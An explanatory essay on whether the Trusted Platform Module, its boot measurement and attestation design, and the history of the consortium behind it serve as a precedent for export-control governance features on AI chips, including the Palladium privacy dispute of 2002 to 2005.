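# The Trusted Platform Module as a precedent for certified governance features on AI chips

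## What a TPM does, and what governance features on AI chips would do

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a standardised security component that holds cryptographic keys for a computer, records what software the computer has started, and can send a signed copy of that record to a remote party. Rival computer makers began specifying it together in 1999. Their consortium, now called the Trusted Computing Group, still maintains the specification. The group says TPMs are in over two billion devices, including a few printers and washing machines.

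AI chips are the specialised processors that train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that American officials have no reliable way of learning who holds a chip once it has left the country. This problem has led to proposals for on-chip governance mechanisms, which are features in or beside an AI chip that let someone other than its owner verify or limit its use. Supporters cite the TPM as evidence that competing firms can agree on such a feature, have outsiders certify it and ship it in large numbers. The strength of that evidence depends on what a TPM does.

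### The endorsement key

A signed report is of little use to a reader who cannot tell whether a genuine TPM signed it. The TPM's endorsement key makes it possible to check. It is a pair of keys, one public and one private, which the TPM derives from a secret seed that never leaves it. The chance of two TPMs having the same pair is negligible. A certificate, usually issued by the TPM's manufacturer, confirms that the public key belongs to a genuine TPM that follows the specification. Without certification from a trusted party, an endorsement key is no better than a key that any program could generate (Trusted Computing Group, *Trusted Platform Module Library*, 2019). The computer's maker can add its own certificate to certify that this TPM is in this machine and has a trustworthy connection to the code that takes the first measurements.

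A permanent, unique and checkable identity can also be used for tracking. If every service saw the same endorsement key, the services could pool their records of one machine. To prevent this, the TPM signs its reports with separate attestation keys, and the owner can create as many of these as he likes. To get one certified, the owner sends its public half to a certificate authority along with the endorsement certificate. The authority encrypts a secret so that only the TPM with that endorsement key can recover it, and the TPM releases the secret only if the new attestation key is loaded in the same TPM. When the owner returns the correct secret, the authority certifies the attestation key. Anyone who later sees a report signed with that key can tell that it came from a genuine TPM, but not which one. The authority can link the attestation key to the endorsement key, so the owner has to trust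 it not to reveal the link.

### Measurements, registers and a three-step boot

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software, taken before the software runs. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single character of the file produces an unrelated string. The TPM collects measurements in a small set of platform configuration registers. Software cannot simply write a value into one of them. Restarting the machine returns the registers that record the boot to a known starting value, and from then on the TPM offers only one way of changing them, which the specification calls "extend":

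new register = Hash(old register || measurement)

The two bars mean that the TPM joins the two strings end to end before hashing them. Because the old value goes into the new one, the register depends on every measurement since the restart and on their order. In practice, each value represents one unique sequence, according to Osborn and Challener (2013). They also describe the rule that the record's reliability depends on. Starting from power-on, each piece of code measures the next piece and extends a register *before* running it.

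A toy version shows why the order matters. Suppose registers and measurements are two-digit numbers, and the "hash" joins the register and the measurement into a four-digit number, squares it and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. The first instructions the processor runs measure the rest of the motherboard's firmware and get 41. The firmware measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, and gets 17. The bootloader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, and gets 63. Now suppose an attacker has replaced the bootloader with an altered one, whose measurement is 58.

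| Step | Original bootloader | Altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware measured | 0041² mod 97 = **32** | 0041² mod 97 = **32** |
| Bootloader measured | 3217² mod 97 = **62** | 3258² mod 97 = **48** |
| Kernel measured | 6263² mod 97 = **18** | 4863² mod 97 = **72** |

The register should read 18, but it reads 72. The attacker's code is now running, but it can't write 18 to the register because the TPM has no command for that. It also couldn't have prevented the entry, because the firmware recorded the 58 before the altered bootloader executed its first instruction. The code could load a doctored kernel and still send the TPM 63, the value for the genuine kernel, but the result would still be 72, as the right-hand column shows. Everything recorded after the first altered component is suspect, but the record of that component remains.

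In the toy example, the altered bootloader has one way left to hide the change. If it extends the register with 08 instead of 63, then 4808² mod 97 is 18 and the trace is gone. Anyone can find that 08 by trying at most a hundred numbers. With SHA-256, a common hash function with a 256-bit output, the same search would take about 10^77 attempts. The record's security depends on that difference, so the choice of hash function matters a good deal.

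Real machines spread the measurements over several registers. *OLS: Linux and trusted computing* (LWN.net, 2005) described one register for the state of the hardware, another for the bootloader and a third for the kernel. The argument still holds, because the altered bootloader shows up in its own register.

Nothing measures the chain's first instructions before they run, and nothing on the machine checks whether the TPM stores and reports faithfully. The specification calls such components roots of trust, meaning that everything else relies on their correct behaviour and that nobody could detect their misbehaviour. There is one root for measurement, one for storage and one for reporting. Software cannot close this gap, so the Trusted Computing Group expects confidence in these parts to come from certificates about how their makers built them and from technical evaluation by competent experts.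 The design therefore needs outside certification, since a buyer has no other way to find out whether the roots are sound.

### Remote attestation and sealing

In remote attestation, a device sends a distant party, the verifier, a signed report showing what the device is and what software it runs. The verifier first sends a random number that it has never used before. The TPM hashes the chosen registers together and signs the result and the random number with an attestation key, producing a signed statement called a "quote". The random number prevents the machine from replaying a quote that it saved before its bootloader was compromised.

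From the register value alone, the verifier can tell that something differs, but not what. So the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements, outside the TPM because the log can grow very large and needs no special protection. In the toy case, an accurate log reads 41, 58, 63. The verifier repeats the arithmetic, gets 72, which matches the signed value, and looks up the unfamiliar 58. If the attacker edits the log to read 41, 17, 63, the arithmetic gives 18, which does not match the signed value. The attacker can also delete the log, but a machine that cannot produce its log does not pass the check.

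The TPM is designed to prevent an attacker from getting a homemade message signed as if it were a quote. Every message that the TPM generates about itself begins with a fixed marker. When outside software submits data to be signed with an attestation key, the TPM checks the opening bytes. If it finds the marker, it does not issue the internal ticket that is required for signing with that key.

The cryptography in attestation is easier than establishing which measurements are good. The verifier must either keep a list of acceptable hashes, and revise it with every update, or have the machine record who signed each piece of code and trust the signers. In 2005, a reader of LWN.net's account doubted that the first approach would ever suit a general-purpose computer. He thought it just about worked on a closed games console, but would break as soon as users installed programs and vendors issued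 patches. An AI chip is probably closer to the console, since one company writes its firmware. Even a perfect match proves only that the software is the expected software, and the quote would look the same if that software had a security hole.

Sealing uses the registers without involving a remote party. The TPM encrypts a piece of data, often the key to a disk, and releases it only when the registers hold specified values. If the owner seals a disk key to the value 18, a machine with the altered bootloader can't get it. A thief who moves the disk to another computer can't get it either, because that computer's TPM lacks the key needed to decrypt it. The owner should keep another copy of the disk key somewhere safe, because the sealed copy can't be recovered if the motherboard burns out.

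A TPM records and reports what software runs, but it does not stop that software from running. In the example, the altered bootloader ran, the kernel ran after it, and the user might have noticed nothing. The specification allows a computer to enter any state, including an insecure one, and requires only that it report that state accurately. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module* (2009), the international standard based on the earlier TPM 1.2, contains the same principle and also lets the owner switch the TPM off. Any consequence of a bad measurement has to come from elsewhere, such as a company network that refuses the machine's connection. Sealing is the closest a TPM comes to enforcement, and even then the computer keeps working while some of its data stays locked.

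### A separate chip, or firmware in the processor

The specification defines how a TPM must behave, but not how it must be built. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, with its own processor and memory, that exchanges commands with the rest of the computer over a slow connection. A firmware TPM provides the same functions through firmware that runs inside the main processor's package, in a protected mode that ordinary programs cannot enter. Intermediate designs put dedicated security hardware inside a larger chip.

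The difference hardly matters for the software that uses the TPM. Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* explains that Windows uses any compatible TPM in the same way, and it takes no position on which kind a computer maker should choose. The US Department of Defense's *TPM Use Cases* says that both forms satisfy the department's requirement. The difference may be large for an attacker with physical access to the computer. The Trusted Computing Group's article *How the TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years* claims the highest level of tamper resistance for the discrete chip, on the grounds that its makers design and evaluate it for that purpose. The article does not claim this for a TPM integrated into another chip, and it describes the firmware TPM as protected by separation from other programs on the same processor.

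The figure of "over two billion devices" includes every device with a TPM, whatever form the TPM takes. It is evidence that hard-to-attack TPMs are widely deployed only if those are the forms deployed in large numbers.

### Three governance mechanisms

CNAS set out the case for on-chip governance in *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) and added detail in a working paper that December. Most proposals in this field are for location verification, operating licences or verifiable reporting.

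Location verification produces evidence of roughly where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. Exporters and the US Commerce Department would rely on the result. CNAS's December paper recounts a smuggling case in which the buyer set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. An inspector's visit shows only where the chips are that day, but a server can repeat the check daily. However, the method fails if another device near the server can respond in place of the chip. To prevent this, the chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy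 out of it, like the endorsement key in a TPM.

An operating licence is a signed permission that expires after a set time or a set amount of computation. Without a valid licence, the chip stops working or slows down. If a chip were diverted, the government that approved its export, or the manufacturer acting on that government's behalf, would make it useless by not renewing the licence. CNAS stresses that it does not advocate a remote switch for turning chips off at will. The holder would know in advance what the licence allowed, and issuing a new one could require the agreement of several parties, including companies as well as governments. A good part of the later political dispute is about whether this difference between a licence and a remote switch would reassure buyers in other countries.

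Verifiable reporting lets a chip's user make claims about the chip's work that someone else can check, such as how much computation a training run used or which dataset went into it. A regulator would rely on such reports, as would a state that wanted to know whether the other signatories to an agreement limiting large training runs were complying. This appeals to AI developers because they can report the total computation without revealing their code or data.

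These three features differ in how closely they resemble what a TPM does. Verifiable reporting is close to remote attestation, in which a TPM attests to which software started, but the chip would also have to count its own operations in a way that is hard to falsify. Location verification needs a certified key and an accurate clock at the other end. An operating licence is the least similar, because a TPM does not stop a computer from operating. In the design that CNAS's January report sketches, every high-performance data-centre AI chip would contain a hardened security module that blocked the chip from operating unless its firmware, and its licence if it needed one, were valid and up to date. A record of TPMs working well would therefore be fair evidence that on-chip reporting could work, but rather weak evidence that on-chip enforcement could.

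### What would make the TPM a precedent

A useful precedent should share the features that make the new thing difficult. For governance features on AI chips there are five obvious ones.

A good precedent for governance features on AI chips would be one that several competing vendors have built, since a feature that only one AI chip maker adopts gives buyers a reason to go to another. The TPM meets this criterion well. Microsoft notes that many manufacturers make TPMs, and Microsoft is one of them, through the Pluton security processor on some CPUs.

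The specification for a governance feature should be public, so that a suspicious buyer or a foreign government can read what the feature is supposed to do. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page has the current version, dated March 2026, along with older versions and long lists of corrections to them. The list for one 2016 revision has reached version 1.16. Maintaining the specification matters as much as publishing it, because cryptographic algorithms become less secure over time. *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announces new algorithms for endorsement and attestation keys, which the group expects to withstand attacks by quantum computers. A published specification does not prove that a given chip follows it.

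The third feature is therefore certification by outsiders, which the TPM has under two schemes, Common Criteria and FIPS 140. The public archive sec-certs holds a December 2025 revision of the TPM's protection profile, the Common Criteria document that states the requirements for this class of product.

A feature that works in the laboratory may still fail in mass deployment because of its price, manufacturing yield or inconvenience to users. Nobody disputes that TPMs are widespread, but the exact number is uncertain. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) claims that over two billion devices have a TPM, but it wrote in March 2026 that "more than a billion devices include TCG technologies". Both figures come from the body that promotes the standard, and a count of devices shipped doesn't show how many owners have ever used their TPM.

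The comparison depends on the last feature, that the reports should go to third parties who act on them. A TPM that unlocks its owner's disk serves its owner, whereas a governance feature would serve somebody else, perhaps against the owner's wishes. Computer games, an example in both CNAS reports, are a good precedent for this arrangement. According to CNAS, many multiplayer games now work with the TPM to prevent cheating. The game's publisher relies on a component inside the player's machine, and the player may be the person trying to defeat it. But each report gives the example only one sentence, with no figures on how well the method works. A banned player also loses only a game account, while a smuggler with a few thousand AI chips has far more at stake and can pay for a laboratory. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced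 attacker with physical access to the hardware.

A sixth test should therefore measure how well the component has withstood an owner who can open it and wants to break it. The other candidates for closest precedent look different under that test. They are smart cards such as bank cards, which must keep a secret from whoever is carrying them; the security chips in phones, which can refuse to start unapproved software; and the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a back door for government officials. CNAS lists the TPM next to the iPhone and Google's checks on its own data centres, but never calls it the closest precedent. It praises Apple's Secure Enclave as a good model and treats Clipper as the mistake to avoid.

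## 1999–2003: Rival computer makers agree on one security chip

On 11 October 1999, three rival PC makers, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard (HP) and IBM, and two of their main suppliers, Intel and Microsoft, announced an industry group for PC security called the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance. According to its launch press release (Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, 1999), companies with networked PCs could already buy smart cards, biometric readers and encryption software, but the PCs had no standard set of hardware functions on which to base trust in the machine. The founders wanted to supply those functions and expected to profit from doing so. They cited a Forrester Research forecast that online trade between businesses would grow from $43 billion in 1998 to $1.3 trillion in 2003.

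The planned specification would cover the storage of confidential data, random numbers for encryption keys, and electronic signatures. The founders were also looking for ways to check a PC's firmware, boot record and operating system and to report the result. They promised that owners would keep complete control over the information on their computers.

Computerworld reported at the time that the five companies shared a goal but had different expectations. The *Study on the Impact of Trusted Computing on Identity and Identity Management* by FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity, dates the alliance to January 1999, nine months before the announcement, so the companies may have had some months to settle their differences in private. The study adds that companies joining from October had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

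### The first specifications

The alliance released a first public draft in August 2000 and version 1.0 early in 2001. Tech Monitor, a trade news site, lists three documents from that year: a specification for the Trusted Platform Module, another for its use in a PC, and a standard way of measuring compliance. The first specification applied to any kind of device, so the second had to adapt it to PCs. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance's *Trusted Platform Module Protection Profile* (2002), written for laboratories to test chips against, is evidently a later version of the compliance document.

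Manufacturers built to version 1.1b, dated 22 February 2002, which mainly corrected the earlier text. According to the change history in the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) Main Specification* (2002), the drafters removed commands that belonged to the software layer above the chip, tidied the audit commands and then worked through errata. The errata had reached number 85 less than seven months after the vote on version 1.1.

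The document is 332 pages long. According to its table of contents, about eighty of those pages define data structures and constants, while the chapter headed "Protection" takes up two. Those proportions make sense for a standard among rivals, because software written for one company's TPM will fail on another's if the two chips format a key differently. The companies therefore had to agree on formats down to the byte, but each manufacturer could largely work out for itself how to build a chip that resists attack and have a laboratory judge the result.

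The founders did not aim especially high on that second point. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of the European Union's data protection authorities, expected trusted platforms to reach no more than EAL3 (*Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms*, 2004). EAL levels run from 1 to 7 and measure how thoroughly a laboratory has examined a product. Bank cards with chips needed EAL4 or slightly higher.

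### Millions of chips, one computer maker

By the spring of 2003 three chipmakers, Atmel, Infineon and National Semiconductor, were selling TPMs that followed the specification, but almost nobody was putting them into computers. National Semiconductor's marketing director for PC products said that IBM was "about the only company in production" (Merritt, 2003, *New group aims to secure PCs, PDAs, cell phones*). IBM said it had shipped millions. HP, a founder of the alliance, had shipped none, although the chips typically cost about $5.

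When version 1.0 came out, IBM had already designed its own encryption chips and added them to its NetVista desktops, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (2001). To meet the standard, IBM could adapt something it already sold, whereas the other computer makers would have had to add a part that few programs used.

Computer makers may also have been slow to adopt version 1.1 because they were waiting for Microsoft. A Microsoft product manager told Tech Monitor that version 1.1 did not match the company's plans for Palladium, a proposed protected mode for Windows, and that he was optimistic about version 1.2. Microsoft and Jim Ward, the IBM security specialist who had led the talks with the press, both declined to comment on whether the mismatch explained the slow adoption. Ward attributed it to companies moving at different speeds.

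The others followed. In slides from July 2003, the Trusted Computing Group (2003) listed an HP desktop alongside IBM's machines. By June 2004 the list also included several HP notebooks, an Intel motherboard and a Fujitsu notebook series. The founders had taken under two years to agree on a specification and almost five to get a handful of product lines on sale.

### From unanimity to two-thirds

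The alliance ended before this happened. Its successor, the Trusted Computing Group, announced itself on 8 April 2003. That week Ward, who became the new group's chairman, told Tech Monitor that the alliance's *steering committee* had needed unanimity. One or two dissenting companies on it could stop a decision, though he said this rarely happened. The committee probably consisted of the five founders, the only companies named in the alliance's copyright notice, so an ordinary member apparently had no veto. Tom's Hardware's *Staying In Control With Trusted Platform Modules* gives a more doubtful account. It blames the alliance's structure for its end, saying that any of the 200 members could postpone or block a decision until a new consortium took over and gave the decisions to a few "promoters". It also wrongly dates the takeover to April 2004.

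The veto does not seem to have been the main reason for the change either. *TCG Update for ISPAB* (Wiseman, 2004), a briefing by an Intel security architect to a US government advisory board, gave three others: the alliance was not a formal organisation, lacked transparency and had no policy on intellectual property. The founders also wanted specifications for phones, handheld computers and servers. *Trusted Computing Group Forms* (Fisher, 2003) reported that most members of the alliance learned of its end from a mass e-mail sent at about the same time as the press release. To carry on, they had to join the new group and pay between $7,500 and $50,000 a year.

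The new group had three tiers of membership. Promoters joined by invitation only, and the first were AMD, HP (which had absorbed Compaq), IBM, Intel and Microsoft. Contributors could work on the specifications and elect some of their own to the board, while adopters mainly wanted to use the specifications. According to the Trusted Computing Group's slides, the board of promoters and elected contributors decides by a two-thirds majority, and the working groups below it decide by simple majority or two-thirds.

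Tom's Hardware was wrong to say that only promoters had a vote, but it was nearly right that they held the power. By June 2004 Sony and Sun had become promoters, and the group had 69 members: 7 promoters, 50 contributors and 12 adopters. Wiseman's chart of the board lists nine directors, seven from promoters and two from contributors (Seagate and VeriSign). If each director had one vote, a decision needed six, so the promoters could pass one even if both contributors and one promoter opposed it. Blocking a decision took four votes, so the two contributors would have needed two promoters to join them. The change therefore removed the single-company veto but left the largest firms in control.

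The patent rules probably mattered as much as the voting rules. Members of the alliance had to disclose patents that bore on the specification, but they did not have to license them. A company could build and sell TPMs and then receive a demand for royalties from a competitor that had helped to write the text. Members of the new group also had to license such patents to one another on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which allow a patent's owner to charge for it but not to refuse a rival a licence or single one out for a worse price. The published specification gives outsiders permission to copy the text for internal use but no patent licence, so a manufacturer had a strong reason to join before building to it.

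The present rules are much the same. According to its membership pages, the Trusted Computing Group charges contributors $15,000 a year, gives them full voting rights in the working groups and applies the same patent terms to every tier. Government agencies can join the working groups for free but cannot vote. The group's *Industry Participation* lists France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, among the participants.

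### What version 1.2 fixed and what it left open

The group published version 1.2 in the autumn of 2003. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 1 Design Principles* (2003) has the date 2 October, and the public announcement followed on 5 November. (The group's own history page puts it in 2004.)

Some of the additions closed technical gaps. The processor and the TPM could now exchange commands in a protected session. A new counter that could only go up let software detect when someone had replaced a current record with an old copy. A feature called locality let the TPM distinguish commands sent by a trusted process inside the machine from those sent by ordinary software. The TPM also got a small area of protected storage for general use.

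Other additions addressed complaints about privacy and control. Under version 1.1b, owners had to rely on a certificate authority to keep the link between their attestation and endorsement keys secret. Version 1.2 added direct anonymous attestation, in which the TPM uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a genuine endorsement key without revealing which one, so no authority learns the link. Version 1.2 also let an owner, such as an employer, delegate selected TPM functions to the person using the computer. The Article 29 Working Party, which had met with the group several times during 2003, was pleased to see several of its suggestions in the text.

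The Working Party was less pleased with how much remained optional. Manufacturers did not have to implement the new features of version 1.2, and the Working Party expected that not every platform would have all of them. Applications would choose between anonymous attestation and the certificate authority, so a service could require the certificate authority even if the user's TPM supported anonymous attestation. The owner decided whether to delegate anything.

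The main text was also incomplete by design. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 1.2 Main Specification* page warns that a manufacturer needs a second document, specific to the type of device, to find all the requirements for building a TPM. TPMs had to support the RSA encryption algorithm, while other public-key algorithms were optional. Wiseman's remark that "some systems" were robust against someone moving a TPM to a different computer suggests that this protection varied between systems.

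Version 1.2 lets manufacturers include a command that allows the owner to erase the endorsement key and create a new one. This helps protect the privacy of someone who sells a used laptop. On an AI chip, the same command would defeat a location check, because a smuggler could erase the identity under which the exporter had registered the chip.

### Would AI chip makers agree?

Several of the companies that would have to agree on a governance feature have already worked together on the TPM. AMD was one of the Trusted Computing Group's first promoters. Nvidia was a contributor by July 2003, and ATI, the graphics-chip company that AMD later bought, had joined as an adopter. Google and Microsoft, which now design their own AI accelerators, were both on the board after the election that the group announced (Trusted Computing Group, 2014). These firms know how to write a common specification with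 competitors, and they could copy the group's patent and voting rules.

The companies designed the feature they agreed on in 2003 for their own customers, though. The group committed to keeping owners "in full control" of their computers and to shipping TPM features switched off until the owner opted in. Wiseman's briefing describes a use very similar to an operating licence. When a thief connects a stolen computer to the internet, an automatic check against a database identifies it, and the computer can be disabled at its next start. A company would gladly pay for this because it locks out the thief, whereas an AI chip that did the same on behalf of an export authority would lock out the buyer.

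This makes it hard to see Nvidia or AMD offering a location check unprompted. It adds cost and gives foreign buyers a reason to be suspicious. A common standard removes the disadvantage of going first among the firms that adopt it, but not against a Chinese manufacturer that stays outside. A two-thirds vote can stop one company from blocking a specification, but it can't make that company build the chip. HP helped found the alliance in 1999 and had a say in everything that followed, but it still had no TPM on sale in April 2003.

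Companies that design accelerators largely for their own data centres are in a different position. Google does not need to worry that a location check will put off buyers if it keeps the chips. But if a regulator wants verifiable reports of how much computation a training run used, Google would be reporting on itself with hardware it designed. Wiseman argued for outside certification even for ordinary PCs, and the case is stronger when the vendor is also the one being inspected.

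Governments can create the missing commercial interest. If the United States allowed chips with a certified location check into markets where exports are otherwise barred or slow to be approved, Nvidia and AMD would each have sales to gain from the feature, much as the founders of 1999 hoped to gain from online trade. Google and Microsoft would gain less, to the extent that they sell computing time rather than chips. Specifying, certifying and shipping such a feature takes several years, so the incentive would also depend on the export rules lasting that long. A chip maker that expects the next administration to drop the rules might reasonably wait.

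## 2002–2005: The dispute over who controls the computer

Much of the public argument about the TPM concerned Palladium, a larger Microsoft project that needed a TPM. Palladium was a plan for a protected area inside Windows PCs, and Microsoft gave Newsweek an exclusive first look at it in June 2002. *The Big Secret* (Levy, 2002) described a remade PC that would ensure security, privacy and intellectual property rights. The intellectual property aim accounts for much of the alarm that followed, because a film studio that wants to protect its rights on a PC has to protect them from the PC's owner.

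Microsoft at first expected Palladium eventually to stop viruses and worms and to block hackers and spammers, and thought the first parts might ship as early as 2004, according to eWeek's *Microsofts Latest Security Plan*. A year later, in a technical FAQ, Microsoft (2003) denied that the technology would stop spam or viruses by itself and blamed media hype for the idea. By then the project had been renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB), though people kept using the old name.

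### What Palladium would have added to a TPM

Microsoft planned to run a small second kernel, the nexus, next to the ordinary Windows kernel. Programs written for the nexus would have their own memory, which no other software, including Windows, could read or change. Other software would also be unable to intercept keystrokes sent to these programs or the output they sent to their part of the screen. The programs could also seal data and attest to their own identity. Only sealing and attestation relied on the TPM, and they needed the forthcoming version 1.2. The other features required new processors, chipsets, USB hardware and graphics hardware.

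The isolation would have made attestation much more useful. A TPM's registers show what software started, but an accurate quote from an ordinary PC can't show whether another program has since tampered with a media player's memory. With Palladium, a film studio could have received a report on a media player that no other program on the machine could tamper with. Microsoft promised protection only against other software, however, and did not claim to stop someone with physical access from attacking the hardware.

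In June 2003, *Secure PC Effort Continues* (Directions on Microsoft, 2003) questioned whether Microsoft's plan would be ready for Longhorn, the next version of Windows, and said hardware makers would probably resist redesigning so many parts for uncertain demand. Mario Juarez, a Microsoft product manager, was quoted in two conflicting articles from the company's hardware conference in May 2004. CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that Microsoft had put the project aside. In eWeek's *Microsoft: Palladium Is Still Alive and Kicking* (2004), Juarez denied this and said a first version would still ship with Longhorn. Both articles said the problem was that customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs for the nexus. By the end of the month, *NGSCB* (Cherry, 2004) described a major revision of a technology that Microsoft had never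 fully developed.

Schoen (2005) reported from the following year's conference that Longhorn would not include NGSCB or any support for remote attestation. According to IT World Canada, Microsoft's staff argued that the project continued as support for TPMs and a feature called secure startup. In Longhorn, the TPM would hold the key to an encrypted disk, which mainly protects data on lost laptops.

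Microsoft gave a commercial reason, so the critics can't take much credit. A governance feature that required AI developers to rewrite their training code would probably meet the same resistance. A location check in a chip's firmware would not require them to do this.

### Anderson, Stallman and the fear of remote control

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, published the first version of his *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) within days of the Newsweek article. (TCPA was the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance.) He argued more fully in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that the technology would give control of a PC to whoever wrote the software running on it.

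Anderson thought that Microsoft stood to gain more from making it harder for customers to leave than from stopping piracy. He noted that economists had concluded that a software company is worth about as much as it would cost all its customers to switch to a competitor. A law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office in 2003 had to install OpenOffice, train its staff and convert its files. After five years of receiving protected documents from a thousand clients, the firm would also need a signed certificate from each client before moving that client's documents. Few firms would bother, so Microsoft could raise its prices.

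Anderson also worried about censorship. If programs check a downloaded blacklist before opening a file, somebody can block a file by adding it to the list. He expected this to begin with a police order against child pornography and spread to libel cases, and he thought a dictatorship could use it to delete everything a dissident had ever written. He acknowledged that an owner could turn the chip off, but it would then withhold the keys to the owner's files and bank account. He guessed that by 2008 owners might find the consequences of turning it off intolerable.

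Anderson presented the international version of this argument at a symposium in Berlin in July 2003. He suggested that in 2010 an American president might have two red buttons on her desk, one to send missiles to China and one to turn off all the PCs there, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. A heckler asked about the button for Europe. Anderson admitted that he was exaggerating, but only slightly. German officials later raised related worries, as did Nvidia when it opposed kill switches.

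Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, asked in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002) whom a computer should obey, and renamed the technology "treacherous computing". He imagined a boss who e-mails a risky order that later disappears, so the employee can't prove who made the decision. An employee told by e-mail to shred audit documents also couldn't expose the order by forwarding it to a reporter, because the reporter's computer would refuse to open it.

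Stallman had little faith in consumer choice, because once people depend on a program, its publisher can change the terms. If only the new machines can open the latest Word documents, many people will buy one for sensible reasons. He therefore wanted organised opposition rather than individual refusal.

### What the chip itself could do

Some of the criticism had little to do with the TPM. David Safford, an IBM researcher speaking for himself and not the company, tested the critics' claims on a machine with the chip. In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, Safford (2002) complained that they had failed to distinguish between the chip, Palladium and digital rights management (DRM), which is software that controls how people view and copy music and films. In an early version of his FAQ, Anderson wrote that the chip took charge at power-on, then checked and ran each piece of software. The actual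 chip answered requests and controlled nothing. It had no list of approved hardware or of revoked serial numbers. By August 2003 Anderson was describing a passive component, but he attributed the difference to a new version of the design. Safford had the stronger case, because he was describing the chips that IBM already sold.

The fears look different once the TPM's part in each is separate from the rest.

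| Feared use | Could a TPM do it alone? | What else it required |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an unapproved operating system from starting | No | Firmware that blocks software |
| Deleting pirated songs or banned documents | No | A program that takes orders from a distant server |
| Locking a file to one program | Partly, by sealing it to the machine's software condition | Isolation between programs, as in Palladium |
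| Turning away people with the wrong browser | Partly, by signing a record of the boot | An operating system that measures the browser too, and a certified endorsement key |

In practice, TPMs lacked the certified key. Safford explained that IBM had never recorded its chips' endorsement keys because no customer had asked it to. IBM was then almost the only company shipping TPMs, so an outsider could have verified hardly any of the TPMs in use as genuine.

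Safford shared the critics' contempt for DRM, which he called stupid, but he thought condemning the chip because it could be used for DRM was like banning encryption because terrorists can use it. The comparison fits sealing, which owners can use for their own purposes. It fits attestation less well, because the chip's report goes to someone else, who may be able to require it.

### Schoen's argument against attestation

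Seth Schoen, staff technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, based his argument on that difference. In *Trusted Computing* (October 2003), he praised sealed storage as ingenious and rejected the common belief that PCs with the new hardware would refuse to run existing programs. He wanted most of the technology but objected to one part of it.

He started from a fact that computer users take for granted, that a website cannot reliably identify the software a visitor runs. If a bank's site requires Internet Explorer, a customer can still use it by setting another browser to identify itself as Internet Explorer. When MSN, Microsoft's online service, briefly blocked other companies' browsers, people got in the same way.

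Attestation would let a website's operator verify which browser a visitor was using. The computer's owner could still decline to send a report, but could not send a false one. The operator could then turn away anyone who declined or whose report showed a browser the operator did not accept, whether for security or only to make sure that visitors saw the site's advertisements.

With attestation, reverse engineering would no longer be enough to make other software work with Microsoft's. Samba is a free program that does the job of a Windows file server, and its developers wrote it by studying how Microsoft's servers communicate. A Windows PC could require proof that the software at the other end came from Microsoft, and Samba could not provide it. Supporters of the TPM answered that attestation was voluntary. Schoen thought this was poor protection for people who would lose access to their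 bank or their own files if they declined.

A year later Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, argued that none of this requires anyone to act in bad faith. A bank that relies on attestation has to decide which software to accept, and showing that a new platform is as secure as the old one might cost millions of dollars. Suppose the review costs $1 million for each platform. That is ten cents per customer if ten million customers use Windows, but $100 per customer if ten thousand use a smaller platform. The bank reviews Windows first and may never review the smaller platform. The smaller platform's developer must then pay to prove its security, or its users must do without the bank. Either way, the platform becomes less attractive.

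Samba's programmers needed no help from Microsoft, but with attestation someone on the Windows side would have to examine and accept their program, and would have little reason to. The programmers couldn't solve that problem by working harder. Even well-meaning developers can create the same obstacle. Netrek's developers wanted outsiders to write compatible programs for their open-source online game, but they also wanted to prevent cheating, so their servers admitted only approved copies. Anyone could read the source code and build a new version, but they couldn't play with it until someone approved it.

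Schoen's cost argument applies fairly directly to AI chips. A government that relies on location or workload reports would have to examine each chip design before trusting it, and a new manufacturer would have fewer sales over which to spread the expense.

Stallman's prediction has come true more clearly on phones than on PCs. In a 2015 postscript to his essay, he wrote that the TPM had totally failed as a tool for enforcing DRM by attestation and was therefore not dangerous. In 2022 he added that the newer TPM 2.0 did support remote attestation and that the threat had become real. But his example of attestation in use was Google's check on Android phones, which prevents some banking apps from running on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android.

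### Owner override

Schoen's remedy was owner override, which would let a computer's owner make its TPM attest to whatever the owner chose. The idea began in October 2002, after people from the alliance and Intel met EFF and asked how to redesign the technology so that it mainly served users. In a sketch published in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy*, Schoen suggested that an owner who was physically at the machine should be able to read data that a program had sealed to keep the owner out. The hardware already had to distinguish a physical action, such as pressing a button, from a software command, and he saw no reason not to use the same mechanism to override a policy.

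Edward Felten, a computer scientist, found the idea interesting but incomplete. In *Schoen: Palladium Can Have an "Owner Override"*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he pointed out that people other than the owner often have physical access to a machine. The 2003 proposal addresses this by requiring the owner's credentials in addition to physical access.

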